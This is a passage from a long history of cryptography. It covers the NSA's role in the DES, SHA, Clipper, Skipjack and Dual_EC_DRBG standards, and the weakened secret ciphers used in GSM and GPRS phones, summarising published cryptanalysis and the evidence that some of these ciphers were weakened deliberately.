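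These scans come from the same agency that made the claim. An NSA memorandum of October 1976 provides separate evidence for Williamson's 1974 paper, and it was written two decades before GCHQ made its claim public. The retyped copies contain mistakes. Williamson's 1976 note gives 25 milliseconds for each basic step of the calculation, which would make a single exchange last nearly four days. His figure of five minutes is correct only if each step takes 25 microseconds, so the typist probably misread the unit. Someone altering the papers later to improve them would have been more likely to fix this error than to add it.

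## What the NSA knew and withheld in public standards, 1973 to 2014

GCHQ could keep non-secret encryption to itself because nobody outside was waiting for it. The NSA had less freedom because in 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), the American government's standards office, began looking for a cipher that banks and companies could share, and it relied on the NSA for advice. The NSA's other job was to break ciphers. Over the next four decades, it worked on two ciphers, a hash function and a random-number generator for public use, and it withheld information about each of them.

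### DES and its unexplained tables

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the traffic between cash machines and a central computer. Without encryption, a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorises a withdrawal and replay it until the machine was empty, according to *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994). Don Coppersmith was on the IBM team that designed the cipher. The NSA gave the team technical advice, and in 1977 NBS adopted the cipher as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

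DES encrypts 64 bits at a time under a 56-bit key. It splits the 64 bits into two halves and scrambles them in 16 rounds, which all follow the same steps:

1. Stretch one half from 32 bits to 48 by using some bits twice.
2. Combine it with 48 bits of the key by XOR, the same bit-flipping operation that combines a keystream with a message. The XOR of two strings has a 1 wherever they differ.
3. Cut the result into eight groups of six bits and look each group up in its own fixed table, called an S-box, which gives four bits.
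4. Shuffle the resulting 32 bits, XOR them into the other half and swap the halves.

Everything in DES is linear except the S-boxes, eight tables of 64 entries each, so without them an analyst could find the key with simple algebra. NBS published the tables, but neither it nor IBM explained how the designers had chosen the numbers. In 1976 a Stanford group that included Diffie, Hellman and Merkle worked out several of the rules behind the tables. The group could not tell what purpose the rules served, and many people suspected a backdoor.

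### How differences reveal a key

The purpose became clear when two Israeli cryptographers, Eli Biham and Adi Shamir (the S in RSA), published a method called differential cryptanalysis. In this chosen-plaintext attack, the analyst chooses pairs of messages that differ in particular bits, gets the target's machine to encrypt them, and studies how the results differ.

This works because the key cancels out. If a and b are two inputs and k is the key, then (a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b. The analyst therefore knows the difference between the two values that enter an S-box without knowing either value.

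Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, give an example with the first S-box. Suppose the six data bits are 000001 in one message and 110101 in the other. The two inputs to the S-box then differ by 110100, whatever the key. Only eight of the 16 possible output differences ever occur, and 16 of the 64 possible input pairs with this difference lead to the same one. In a perfectly even table, four pairs would lead to each output difference.

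Now suppose that the analyst sees an output difference of 1101. Only eight inputs produce it, so only eight values of the six key bits are possible. A second pair of messages gives another list. With all the bit strings written as ordinary numbers, the lists are:

| Data entering the S-box | Output difference | Key values that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 53 | 13 | 7, 17, 23, 29, 35, 37, 41, 51 |
| 33 and 21 | 3 | 0, 20, 23, 32, 35, 52 |

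Only 23 and 35 are on both lists, so two pairs of messages have narrowed 64 possible values to two. A pair with a different input difference can show which is correct.

In the full cipher, the analyst can't see the middle rounds and has to guess a likely path for the difference to take through them. Pairs that follow the path all point to the right key, while the rest point to more or less random ones. The best path Biham and Shamir found holds for two rounds with a probability of about 1 in 234. It has to hold for twelve, which has a probability of 1 in 234^6, or about 1 in 1.6 × 10¹⁴. The analyst needs roughly that many chosen messages, or about 2^47.

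At a conference in 1989, Shamir demonstrated an attack on an eight-round version of DES without explaining how it worked. Biham and Shamir (1991) described the method in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, presented in 1990, and used it to break DES with up to 15 rounds faster than brute force. The later attack on all 16 rounds was the first published one to need less work than trying half the keys, but it requires 1.3 million gigabytes of text chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's own machine. Coppersmith reasonably considered this infeasible.

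### What IBM had known since 1974

DES resisted attack far better than most of its rivals. Biham and Shamir could break FEAL-8, a cipher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, with about 128 chosen messages. DES became very easy to break when they filled its S-boxes with random numbers. Even reordering the original eight S-boxes could cut the number of chosen messages needed from 2^47 to 2^38, a factor of about 500.

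Shortly before Biham and Shamir's book went to press, Coppersmith told them that IBM's team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. His 1994 article listed the design rules. For any input difference, no output difference could come from more than a quarter of the inputs. Changing one input bit had to change at least two output bits, so that a difference would quickly spread to more S-boxes. The team also identified the path it thought most promising for an attacker, which was the one Biham and Shamir later used, and reduced its probability as far as it could, to 35/8192, or about 1 in 234.

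Coppersmith was defending his own work and wrote partly to dispel the suspicion of a backdoor. But NBS published the S-boxes in 1975, when it released the proposed cipher for comment, so nobody could have improved them later to fit his account, and luck would hardly explain how well they resist differential cryptanalysis. That technique appeared in the open literature about 16 years after IBM discovered it.

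It is less clear how much of the credit belongs to the NSA. The encyclopedia article *Data Encryption Standard* quotes Bruce Schneier as saying that academics took two decades to see that the NSA's "tweaks" had improved the cipher. But Coppersmith presented the rules as IBM's, and mentioned the NSA only as a source of technical advice and a party to the discussions about secrecy. The agency did enforce the silence. Walter Tuchman, another member of the team, told the journalist Steven Levy that IBM had to number its documents and lock them in safes: "They said do it. So I did it."

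Coppersmith explained that publishing the design rules would have revealed the technique, which works against many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. Boak's "net advantage" was of the same kind. American banks got a cipher that resisted the attack, while designers elsewhere, including NTT, kept building ciphers that did not. After the Dutch cryptographer Bert den Boer broke NTT's four-round cipher in 1988, NTT moved to eight rounds and then to versions with as many rounds as the user liked. Biham and Shamir's attack was faster than brute force on all of these versions up to 31 rounds.

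The secrecy could also hurt people who distrusted DES. Anyone who replaced the official S-boxes with random ones as a precaution would have made the cipher much weaker.

### The short key and the attack IBM did not plan for

Critics of DES also argued that its 56-bit key was too short, which they could show without secret knowledge. Diffie and Hellman estimated that a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a key every microsecond, could try every key in about a day, at a cost of $5,000 per solution. Researchers proposed longer keys, but NBS did not adopt them. The critics were right that the key was too short. It was the weakest part of the design, because the S-boxes were good enough that brute force remained the most practical attack. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which later replaced DES, has keys of at least 128 bits.

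In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric found a second shortcut, linear cryptanalysis. It exploits cases where the XOR of some input bits equals the XOR of some output bits noticeably more or less than half the time. In the fifth S-box of DES, for example, the second input bit equals the XOR of all four output bits for only 12 of the 64 inputs, where chance would give 32. An analyst can chain such biases through the rounds to learn key bits from known plaintext. The attack needs about a tenth as much text as differential cryptanalysis, and the analyst doesn't have to choose it.

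IBM had a rule that no single output bit should be close to a linear function of the input. As far as Coppersmith could recall, it had no such rule for combinations of output bits, and he acknowledged that one would have made DES more resistant to Matsui's linear cryptanalysis. Designers who knew of that attack would presumably have added the rule. The NSA may have known more than it told IBM, and Coppersmith refused to tell Biham and Shamir whether differential cryptanalysis was the strongest attack his team had. On the available evidence, though, the closed community was 16 years ahead on differential cryptanalysis and had prepared only partly for the closely related linear attack.

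### SHA and the one-bit rotation

The NSA also designed a hash function, which turns a message of any length into a short, fixed-length fingerprint. People who sign a document digitally usually sign its fingerprint. If a forger finds two documents with the same fingerprint, called a collision, a signature on one is also valid for the other. With 160-bit fingerprints, a forger who hashes random documents can expect a collision after about 2^80 attempts.

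NBS, by then renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), issued the Secure Hash Algorithm in 1993. Two years later it published a small change that it said corrected a technical weakness, but it gave no details. Cryptographers call the first version SHA-0 and the second SHA-1.

Both versions expand sixteen 32-bit words of the message into 80 words, making each new word by XORing four earlier ones. The only change in SHA-1 is that it then rotates each new word one bit to the left, moving the leftmost bit to the right-hand end.

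In 1998, Chabaud and Joux showed in *Differential Collisions in SHA-0* that the rotation serves to mix bits from different positions. Without it, each bit of a new word depends only on bits in the same position in earlier words, so the expansion is 32 separate copies of a smaller one that turns 16 bits into 80. The smaller expansion has only 65,536 possible inputs, few enough for a computer to list them all.

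Chabaud and Joux wanted to disturb a message in a few places and cancel each disturbance with further changes, so that the fingerprint stayed the same. They found 128 patterns of disturbance that met their basic conditions. The best led to a collision in about 2^61 steps, half a million times fewer than 2^80. Every disturbance lowers the chance of success by at least a factor of four, so the attacker wants as few as possible. SHA-0 allows patterns with only 27. The rotation in SHA-1 mixes the bit positions, and Chabaud and Joux concluded that a usable pattern for SHA-1 almost certainly needs 100 or more disturbances, which would take at least 4^100, or 2^200, attempts.

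Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux concluded that the 1995 change to SHA had indeed made it safer. Both worked at a French defence ministry laboratory, so they were government researchers, though outside the NSA. The Chinese cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang had independently found the same weakness in the original version in 1997.

The NSA's internal review missed a serious flaw in SHA-0 before the standard came out, but the agency had a repair ready two years before anyone outside is known to have found the problem. Chabaud and Joux mention a report that the NSA had discovered its own collision attack. Users were told to switch, and those who did were better off, but for up to three years they had only the government's word that an unexplained change from a codebreaking agency was a repair. Joux produced an actual SHA-0 collision in 2004, after about 80,000 hours of computer time. The first SHA-1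 collision came in 2017, when researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published two different files with the same fingerprint.

### Clipper and the five reviewers

The NSA withheld its reasons for the published designs of DES and SHA, and for Clipper it withheld the design as well. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) traces Clipper to a telephone scrambler that AT&T announced in 1992. The device used DES, and the government worried that criminals would buy it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the new devices.

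The alternative, announced in April 1993, was a tamper-resistant chip called Clipper. It encrypted calls with Skipjack, a classified NSA cipher with an 80-bit key. At the start of each call, it also sent a copy of that call's key in a form the government could unlock, an arrangement called key escrow. Two agencies would each hold half of the information needed to unlock it and release their halves for a lawful wiretap.

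The public could not examine Skipjack, so NIST invited eleven outside experts to obtain security clearances, study the cipher and report their opinion. Six declined, and the other five, Brickell, Denning and colleagues, wrote *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (1993). The group had some ties to the project. Its members included Tuchman, who had locked up IBM's papers on DES, and David Maher, who was working on AT&T's use of the chip.

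The panel met for three days in June and three in July. It acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many man-years, and that it had concentrated instead on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher. NSA staff described dozens of evaluators, many of whom had spent at least a year trying to break Skipjack. The panel also ran its own tests, some of them on an NSA supercomputer, and looked for weaknesses to differential cryptanalysis. It found no significant risk of a shortcut attack. Skipjack's key is 24 bits longer than that of DES. If the price of computing power halves every 18 months, a brute-force attack on Skipjack would become as cheap as one on DES was in 1993 after 24 × 1.5 = 36 years.

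The reviewers also concluded that Skipjack's strength did not depend on its secrecy, since they had assumed an attacker who knew the algorithm. That assumption follows Kerckhoffs's principle, although the cipher remained classified. The reviewers gave two other reasons for the classification, neither of which concerned the caller's security. People who knew the design could build compatible devices without government access, and foreign experts could learn the NSA's design techniques from it.

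The report was careful, but to accept it, the public had to trust five people who had relied heavily on the NSA's account of its own work.

### The 16-bit checksum

Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Labs, asked how the chip prevented people from using Skipjack while bypassing the escrow. The NSA gave him sample cards containing a related chip and, to his surprise, agreed to let him publish what he found.

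The chip sends the key for each call in a 128-bit package called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The package contains the chip's 32-bit serial number, the 80-bit call key encrypted under the chip's individual key, and a 16-bit checksum. The chip then encrypts the whole package. A receiving chip will not work until it gets a valid package, but it can test only the checksum because it does not have the sender's serial number or individual key.

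A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so about one random package in 65,536 will pass. Cheaters can feed random packages to their own chip until it accepts one, then send that in place of the real one. The call goes through, still fully protected by Skipjack, but a wiretapper who opens the package finds a meaningless key. Blaze found this attack using only the card's ordinary interface, without learning the cipher, the checksum formula or any secret keys.

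He sent his paper to the NSA in April 1994 and found his contacts there "extremely good natured" about it. Someone passed a copy to the *New York Times*, which put the story at the top of its front page. NIST (1994) replied that the system had met its basic objective of giving users very secure communications while still allowing lawful wiretaps. Only the claim about security was fair. The flaw did not help anyone eavesdrop, but it let anyone willing to run a short search evade wiretaps.

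The review panel had postponed its verdict on the escrow system, the part that failed, to a later report. Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his findings, because it needed special hardware when software encryption was becoming almost free, and because a central database of keys would have been a tempting target.

### Skipjack in the open

The NSA declassified Skipjack on 24 June 1998, after the government had given up on Clipper. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first notes, *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998), the next day. Within about a week they could break a version with three of the cipher's 320 XOR operations removed, using 512 chosen messages and a few seconds on a personal computer.

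Biham, Biryukov and Shamir soon came within one round of breaking the full cipher, with an attack described in *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (2005), first presented in 1999. The attack uses a difference that can never occur, whereas their earlier method, ordinary differential cryptanalysis, looks for differences that occur unusually often. If the analyst decrypts the last round of a ciphertext pair with a guessed key and gets the impossible difference, the guess must be wrong. After enough pairs, only the right key is left.

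To find such a difference, they traced one difference forward through 12 rounds and another backward through 12. Where the two meet, the first always leaves one quarter of the block unchanged, while the second always changes that quarter. No pair of messages can do both, so that combination of differences is impossible across the 24 rounds. This was enough to attack 31 of the 32 rounds.

The attack takes about 2^78 steps, compared with 2^80 for brute force, and needs over two million terabytes of memory. It has no practical use and does not extend to all 32 rounds, so the panel's opinion of the full cipher still holds. But the panel did not mention how narrow the margin was, and outsiders measured it within a year of seeing the design. According to the encyclopedia article *Impossible differential cryptanalysis*, the result led Schneier to speculate that the NSA had not known the technique.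 No published evidence settles whether he was right, which would make the one-round margin luck, or whether the designers knew exactly how many rounds they needed and saw no reason to add more.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and its two points

Computers need random numbers to make keys. They usually start from a short secret, called the state, and run it through a generator that produces a long stream of random-looking output. Anyone who learns the state can predict all the later output, including the keys.

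In 2006 NIST published a standard with several generators, one of which, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. That generator uses an elliptic curve, a set of points that can be added together. Adding n copies of a point P gives another point, nP. Computing nP is easy, but finding n from P and nP is infeasible on a large curve. This problem is much like the discrete logarithm problem that protects Williamson's key exchange.

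The standard fixes two points, P and Q. At each step the generator derives a secret number r from its state and computes two things:

- the output, which is the x-coordinate of rQ with its first 16 bits removed
- the next state, which is the x-coordinate of rP

In a short talk in August 2007, *On the Possibility of a Back Door in the NIST SP800-90*, the Microsoft cryptographers Shumow and Ferguson pointed out that some number e must exist for which eQ = P. Someone who knows e can take the point rQ from the output and multiply it by e to get e(rQ) = r(eQ) = rP, which contains the next state.

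The same trick works with the small numbers from Williamson's exchange, where powers modulo 19 take the place of multiples of a point. Let Q be 2 and e be 5, so that P is 2^5 mod 19 = 13. If the generator's secret r is 7, it outputs 2^7 mod 19 = 14 and moves to the state 13^7 mod 19 = 10. An eavesdropper who sees the output and knows e can compute the same state, since 14^5 mod 19 is also 10. This is in effect a key exchange between the generator and whoever holds e, with the generator's next state as the shared key.

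The eavesdropper can easily recover the 16 missing bits by trying all 65,536 possibilities, and a couple of bytes from the next output are usually enough to identify the right one. Shumow and Ferguson needed 32 bytes of output. Many internet protocols send that much random data unencrypted at the start of a connection.

Finding e from P and Q alone is infeasible. But someone who chose the points could have picked e and one of the points, then computed the other point from them. The standard did not explain where Q came from.

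### From the warning to the withdrawal

Shumow and Ferguson showed that a backdoor was possible, but could not show that anyone held the key to it. That November, Schneier brought the problem to a wider audience in *Did NSA Put a Secret Backdoor in New Encryption Standard?* He wrote that the weakness "can only be described as a backdoor", and noted that cryptographers had found a slight bias in the generator's output in early 2006. Some people on the standards committees had known about the problem for longer. *The basic back door*, a page from a research site on Dual EC, cites slides in which John Kelsey of NIST recalled that the issue first came up at a meeting of X9, the American committee for banking standards.

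Like DES, Dual EC had unexplained constants from the NSA, and by 2007 it was widely known that the suspicious tables in DES had in fact protected users. But the silence about Q was much harder to excuse. IBM could not explain its S-boxes without giving away a valuable attack, while an honest designer of Dual EC could have generated Q by hashing a public phrase and published the method without giving anything away.

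Mathematical analysis could not settle the matter either. Biham and Shamir had vindicated the DES S-boxes by rediscovering the attack they were meant to stop. Outsiders understood the Dual EC design completely within about a year of the standard, but they could not tell from it whether somebody had kept the secret number that would make its output predictable.

The standard's history added to the suspicion. NIST had let users mix extra data into the generator, which would have stopped the eavesdropper from predicting its output. A revision in March 2007 added a step that made the output predictable again. *Modification in SP800-90 in March 2007*, from the same research site, suggests that NIST did not know about the backdoor when it added the option, and that the NSA then persuaded it to make the revision. The researchers called this a theory and asked NIST to explain what had happened.

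Better evidence came in September 2013, when newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, that described the agency's programmes for weakening commercial encryption. Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen write in *Dual EC* (2015) that these reports indicated the generator was part of a systematic NSA effort to subvert standards. The number e has never become public.

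By then the public warning was six years old. Dual EC was also far slower than the alternatives, so few engineers would have picked it on its merits. But the security company RSA had made it the default in BSAFE, its toolkit for programmers, and many users never chose a generator. *The Many Flaws of Dual_EC_DRBG* (2013) records that RSA told developers to stop using the default only on 19 September 2013, about two weeks after the newspaper reports. NIST reopened the standard for public comment and dropped the generator from its draft guidance in April 2014.

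Someone else can also take over a backdoor of this kind. The network equipment company Juniper used Dual EC in its firewalls with its own Q. In 2012 someone replaced that Q with a different point, which let anyone who knew the matching e decrypt the private traffic passing through the firewalls. Juniper announced in December 2015 that it had found the unauthorised code.

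## The secret ciphers of GSM phones, 1987 to 2021

GSM, the digital mobile phone system that European engineers developed in the late 1980s, used ciphers whose designs were secret. The designs of DES and SHA were public, although the reasons behind them stayed secret. *Eavesdropping on GSM* (van den Broek, 2011) reports that the rest of the GSM specification is public. By 2000, about 230 million customers relied on two of the secret ciphers, A5/1 and A5/2.

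### What GSM encrypts

Mobile phones before GSM had practically no security, and criminals listened to calls and made their own at other people's expense. GSM's designers wanted a mobile call to be as secure as one on a landline. *Instant Ciphertext-Only Cryptanalysis of GSM Encrypted Communication* (Barkan, Biham and Keller, 2008) explains that the designers therefore protected only the radio link between the phone and the nearest base station. Calls cross the rest of the network unencrypted, and police can tap them there.

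Each SIM card holds a secret master key, and the subscriber's home network has a copy. When a phone connects, the network can send it a random number as a challenge. The SIM combines this number with the master key to compute a response that proves the subscriber is genuine and a 64-bit session key that encrypts the call. The network chooses the cipher and can choose not to encrypt. The phone never checks that the network is genuine, so anyone with a fake base station can make these choices.

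Each operator can choose how to compute the response and the session key, because only the SIM and the home network do this computation. But a phone has to work on every network, so all manufacturers needed the same A5 ciphers. They received the designs on a need-to-know basis under confidentiality agreements. Barkan and colleagues connect GSM's limited security with the politics of the 1980s, when civilians were not supposed to have strong cryptography. A5/1 was also subject to export controls. The agreements presumably let manufacturers build the phones without making a controlled design public. But the arrangement had the same weakness as the French army's codebook, since more people held the secret every year and every phone contained a copy.

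### The 54-bit compromise

Secrecy also hid a political bargain over the key length. Færaas interviewed four men who had worked on the standard for *We Were Pressured to Weaken the Mobile Security in the 80's* (2014), an article in the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten. They had wanted a 128-bit key. According to The Local's *Britain lobbied to weaken security on GSM phones* (2014), they said negotiators from Britain, and possibly other countries, fought this. Jan Arild Audestad of the Norwegian operator Telenor recalled that the British wanted 48 bits.

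The West Germans objected because they wanted protection from East German spies. Computing's *GSM mobile security was weakened after pressure from the UK* quotes Audestad on the outcome, a 64-bit key whose last ten bits were always zero, which left only 54 secret bits. A machine making a billion guesses a second would need about three days to try every 48-bit key, seven months for 54 bits and 585 years for 64.

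Thomas Haug, another leading engineer, said a British delegate had told him that the secret services wanted to eavesdrop more easily. This is hearsay from a quarter of a century earlier, and Computing also mentions possible commercial reasons. But Marc Briceno, who later reverse engineered the ciphers, did find the ten zero bits in every deployed version he examined.

### How A5/1 works

A5/1 is a stream cipher that combines three shift registers, of 19, 22 and 23 bits, and makes them step irregularly. Biryukov, Shamir and Wagner (2000), in *Real Time Cryptanalysis of A5/1 on a PC*, set out the full procedure. A phone sends and receives speech in short frames, one every 4.6 milliseconds, and restarts the cipher for each of them:

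1. Fill all three registers with zeros. Step them 64 times, mixing one bit of the session key into each register at every step.
2. Step them 22 more times, mixing in the frame number, which is public.
3. Run the registers for 100 ticks with irregular stepping and throw away the output.
4. Run them for another 228 ticks. At each tick, XOR the end bits of the three registers to get one bit of keystream. Half of the 228 bits encrypt what the phone sends, and the other half encrypt what it receives.

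The registers step irregularly, according to a majority rule. Each register has one clocking bit near its middle, and it steps only if that bit matches the majority of the three clocking bits. If the bits are 1, 0 and 1, the first and third registers step and the second does not. Each register steps three-quarters of the time, and an eavesdropper cannot tell from the output which ones stepped.

The three registers together hold 19 + 22 + 23 = 64 bits, as many as the key. This small internal state turned out to be the cipher's main weakness. Anyone who learns the state at one moment can run the cipher backwards to the start of the frame, remove the effect of the frame number and recover the key.

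### From the 1994 leak to the attack of 2000

An approximate description of A5/1 leaked in 1994. Ross Anderson and Michael Roe proposed guessing the 41 bits in the cipher's two shorter registers and working out the contents of the longest register from the output. This attack takes about 2^45 steps, or more than a month of computing on a PC from 2000. In 1999 Briceno recovered the exact designs of A5/1 and A5/2 from a phone, and the GSM organisation confirmed to Biryukov and colleagues that Briceno's description of A5/1 was correct.

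That December, a contributor to a cryptography mailing list wrote that nobody would know how strong A5/1 was until cryptographers studied it seriously. John (1999), another subscriber, replied with an announcement he had just received from Adi Shamir, who had worked with Alex Biryukov to break the cipher.

Their attack, which David Wagner also worked on, does most of the computing in advance. The attacker stores many internal states on disk with the output each produces, then searches the keystream of a real call for any of those outputs, needing only one match. A PC's disks could hold about 2^35 states, and a two-minute call passes through about 2^22. With 2^64 possible states, the expected number of matches is 2^35 × 2^22 / 2^64, or 1/128.

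Biryukov and colleagues found flaws that closed the gap. Because the cipher restarts for every frame, some states occur more often than others in real calls, and the attacker can store the common ones. The bits that control the stepping are also badly placed. For about 16 ticks they are separate from the bits that reach the output, so the attacker can directly construct the states whose output begins with a chosen 16-bit pattern. Storing only these states makes the disk searches much faster.

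One version of the attack finds the key in a second from two minutes of keystream, while another takes a few minutes but needs only two seconds of keystream. The precomputed data for either version fits on a handful of 73-gigabyte disks, but producing it takes up to 2^48 steps, and Biryukov and colleagues tested only samples of that computation. To get the keystream, the attacker also has to know exactly what the phone sent during those seconds or minutes. The team made no claim about the security of real networks.

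### Listening without knowing the message

In 2003 Barkan, Biham and Keller published an attack that, unlike earlier ones, did not require knowing any of the conversation. GSM adds error-correcting bits to each message before encrypting it, when it should add them afterwards. Suppose a simple code sends every bit twice. The XOR of the two copies is always 0, so an eavesdropper who XORs the two encrypted copies gets the XOR of two keystream bits from the ciphertext alone. GSM's actual code turns 184 bits into 456, and each of the 272 extra bits gives a similar relation between keystream bits.

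A well-funded organisation could use this to break A5/1. One version of the attack needs about three and a half minutes of an encrypted call, 200 disks of 250 gigabytes each, and a year of preparation on 2,800 PCs. It then finds the key in about 13 minutes on a single PC.

A5/2 was far easier to break. Its designers had weakened A5/1 to make a cipher they could export outside Europe, adding a fourth register of 17 bits that controls how the other three step. One of the 17 bits always starts as 1, so an attacker can try all 2^16 = 65,536 starting values and solve equations for the contents of the other three registers. Soon after Briceno's work, Ian Goldberg and Wagner announced an attack that takes about that many steps. Barkan and colleagues needed only a few dozen milliseconds of an encrypted call and less than a second on a PC to break the cipher.

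They also showed that A5/2 endangered people whose networks never used it. A phone encrypts with the same session key whichever cipher the network selects. An attacker with a fake base station can order the phone to use A5/2, solve for the key, and then use that key to read traffic that the real network encrypts with a stronger cipher.

Many operators' SIM cards also relied on a secret algorithm, a sample design called COMP128, to compute the response and the session key. Briceno and his colleagues reverse engineered it in 1998 and found that about 2^17 chosen challenges reveal the master key, which lets an attacker clone the SIM. A fake base station can collect the responses over the air in a few hours. COMP128 was also the source of the ten zero bits. Nohl (2010) reports in *Attacking phone privacy* that after the break, most operators stopped disclosing which algorithm they used.

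### The public tables of 2009 and 2010

A decade after the reverse engineering, nobody had released a working tool for breaking A5/1. In *Subverting the security base of GSM*, Nohl and Krißler (August 2009) launched a project to build one. They said that intelligence agencies already had A5/1 crackers and that someone had computed tables for breaking the cipher in 2008 but never released them.

The project's tables store only the two ends of long chains of states, because a complete list of states and their outputs would fill dozens of petabytes. To build a chain, the program computes 64 bits of output from a state, treats them as the next state and repeats this many times. An eavesdropper who has 64 bits of keystream continues a chain from there until it reaches a saved end, then recomputes that chain from its beginning to find the state. The 100 discarded ticks make this easier, because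 different states merge as the registers step. *GSM eavesdropping* (Stevenson, 2010), by one of the people who made the tables, puts the share of states that remain possible at 16 per cent.

Nohl reported that four graphics cards had computed the two terabytes of tables in about a month. Phones send many predictable control messages. Using two of them, his program found the key almost 90 per cent of the time, in about five seconds.

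Others gave much lower figures. *Decoding GSM* (2010), by Glendrange, Hove and Hvideberg, who helped make the tables, reported a success rate of 19 per cent with 114 known bits, and van den Broek put the coverage at 22 per cent. These figures are roughly consistent with the higher ones, because 114 bits is only one burst and each control message takes four. With a 20 per cent chance for each burst, an attack using eight bursts, or two messages, would succeed 1 − 0.8^8 = 83 per cent of the time.

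| Attack on A5/1 | What the eavesdropper needs | Advance computation | Storage | Time to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson and Roe, 1994 | a little keystream | none | negligible | over a month on a PC |
| Biryukov and colleagues, 2000 | 2 minutes of keystream | 2^42 to 2^48 steps | 146 to 292 GB | 1 second |
| Biryukov and colleagues, 2000 | 2 seconds of keystream | 2^48 steps | 292 GB | minutes |
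| Barkan and colleagues, 2003 | 3.5 minutes of ciphertext | 2,800 PCs for a year | 50 TB | 13 minutes |
| Nohl, 2010 | two predictable messages | 4 graphics cards for a month | 2 TB | 5 seconds |

The GSM Association, the operators' trade body, had replied in 2009 that the team probably "underestimated its practical complexity" (quoted in Nohl, 2010, *Breaking GSM phone privacy*). An eavesdropper first has to record the call, and on most networks a call jumps to another frequency after every burst. Van den Broek's experiments supported the operators on this point. His cheap receiver could not follow the jumps, and a single wrong bit makes a table search fail. In January 2011 he wrote that nobody had yet captured and decrypted a real conversation with the free tools. That protection did not last, and *A5/1 is in the Air* (Koch, Nettersheim and colleagues, 2025) mentions several YouTube tutorials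 that explain the whole procedure.

### GEA-1's missing 24 bits

GPRS, which gave many people their first mobile internet connection, had its own secret ciphers. A group of experts at ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, designed one of them, GEA-1, in 1998. The work involved six organisations and 429 working days. The internal evaluation concluded that GEA-1 gave "an adequate level of security against eavesdropping".

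Karsten Nohl and Luca Melette described part of the design in 2011 and broke GEA-1 on stage in under 15 minutes, but they did not publish the details. Beierle, Derbez and colleagues published the first full analysis in 2021, in *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*. An anonymous source had given them both ciphers, and they confirmed that the designs were genuine by connecting to commercial phones.

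GEA-1 also has a 64-bit key and three shift registers, called A, B and C, with 31, 32 and 33 bits. It first scrambles the key and some public data into a 64-bit seed, then feeds the seed into all three registers, starting at a different position in the seed for each. All three registers step at every tick. A fixed function turns seven bits from each register into one, and the XOR of the three results is the next keystream bit.

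The flaw is in how the seed fills the registers. Each register bit is the XOR of certain seed bits. The rank of such a procedure is the number of independent register bits. Suppose a four-bit seed fills four register bits with s0, s1, s2 and s0 XOR s1. The last bit follows from the first two, so the rank is 3 and only eight of the 16 combinations can occur.

Beierle and colleagues found that the 64-bit seed can put registers A and C into only 2^40 joint states, because the map from the seed to the two registers has rank 40. The registers hold 31 + 33 = 64 bits between them, so the expected number was about 2^64, roughly 17 million times more.

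An attacker can therefore deal with B separately:

1. Compute the output of register B for all its 2^32 possible states and store the results in a sorted table of 44.5 GiB. One table works for every call.
2. Obtain 65 bits of keystream, at least 24 of them from one frame. Internet traffic begins with predictable headers, so an eavesdropper can guess this much of the message.
3. Go through the 2^40 possible states of A and C. XOR the output of each with the keystream and look for the result in the table.
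4. A match gives the state of all three registers, and running the cipher backwards gives the key.

The last three steps took 25 minutes on a server with four 64-core processors. *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2022) later gave the time on a laptop as 2.5 hours and cited follow-up work that cut the memory needed to 4 MB.

### Evidence that the weakness was deliberate

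To test whether a rank of 40 could have arisen by chance, the team generated a million random pairs of registers with the same lengths as A and C and filled them in the same way. No rank was below 55. Ranks of 59, 58, 57, 56 and 55 occurred 1,490, 366, 86, 26 and 5 times, so each rank was about a quarter as likely as the one above it. If that pattern continues, the chance of a rank of 40, a loss of 24 bits, is about one in 200 trillion. That is close to the odds of picking all six numbers in the German lottery twice in a row, the comparison Christof Beierle made in Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021).

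The design documents suggest that export restrictions were the motive. They required that GEA-1 "should be generally exportable taking into account current export restrictions", and that its designers make it as strong as possible within that limit. They did not specify the restrictions. France had some of the strictest, and a 1998 decree there exempted ciphers breakable in 2^40 trials, which is the strength of GEA-1.

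The match with the French rule is imperfect. The 40-bit exception covered use and import but not supply or export. Another exception in the same decree let companies supply and export civilian mobile phones that lacked end-to-end encryption, and French officials decided the remaining cases using secret criteria. So although there is very strong evidence that somebody weakened GEA-1 on purpose, the evidence about which country's rules they had in mind is circumstantial.

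The result was a backdoor that anyone who learned GEA-1's design could find. It was cruder than the one in Dual EC, where only the holder of a secret number could predict the output. TEA1, a cipher for police radios, has a similar hidden step that shortens its key.

### GEA-2

GEA-2 followed about a year later, after governments had relaxed their export rules. It has a fourth register of 29 bits and a longer seed. Beierle and colleagues found no suspicious loss of rank, but they could still break it in 2^45.1 steps with about 32 GiB of memory. The attacker guesses 21 bits of two registers and combines keystream bits so that the rest of those registers cancels out. The attacker then matches the other two registers against each other, much as in the attack on GEA-1.

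The attack on GEA-2 needs all 1,600 bytes of keystream in a frame. An eavesdropper could obtain this if the victim visited a website the eavesdropper controlled. A full run would take about four months on the same server. With fewer than about 1,468 bits of keystream, the attack is no faster than trying every key. GEA-2 is weaker than a cipher with a 64-bit key should be, but this looks like an ordinary design failure.

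### A5/3 and the attack on KASUMI

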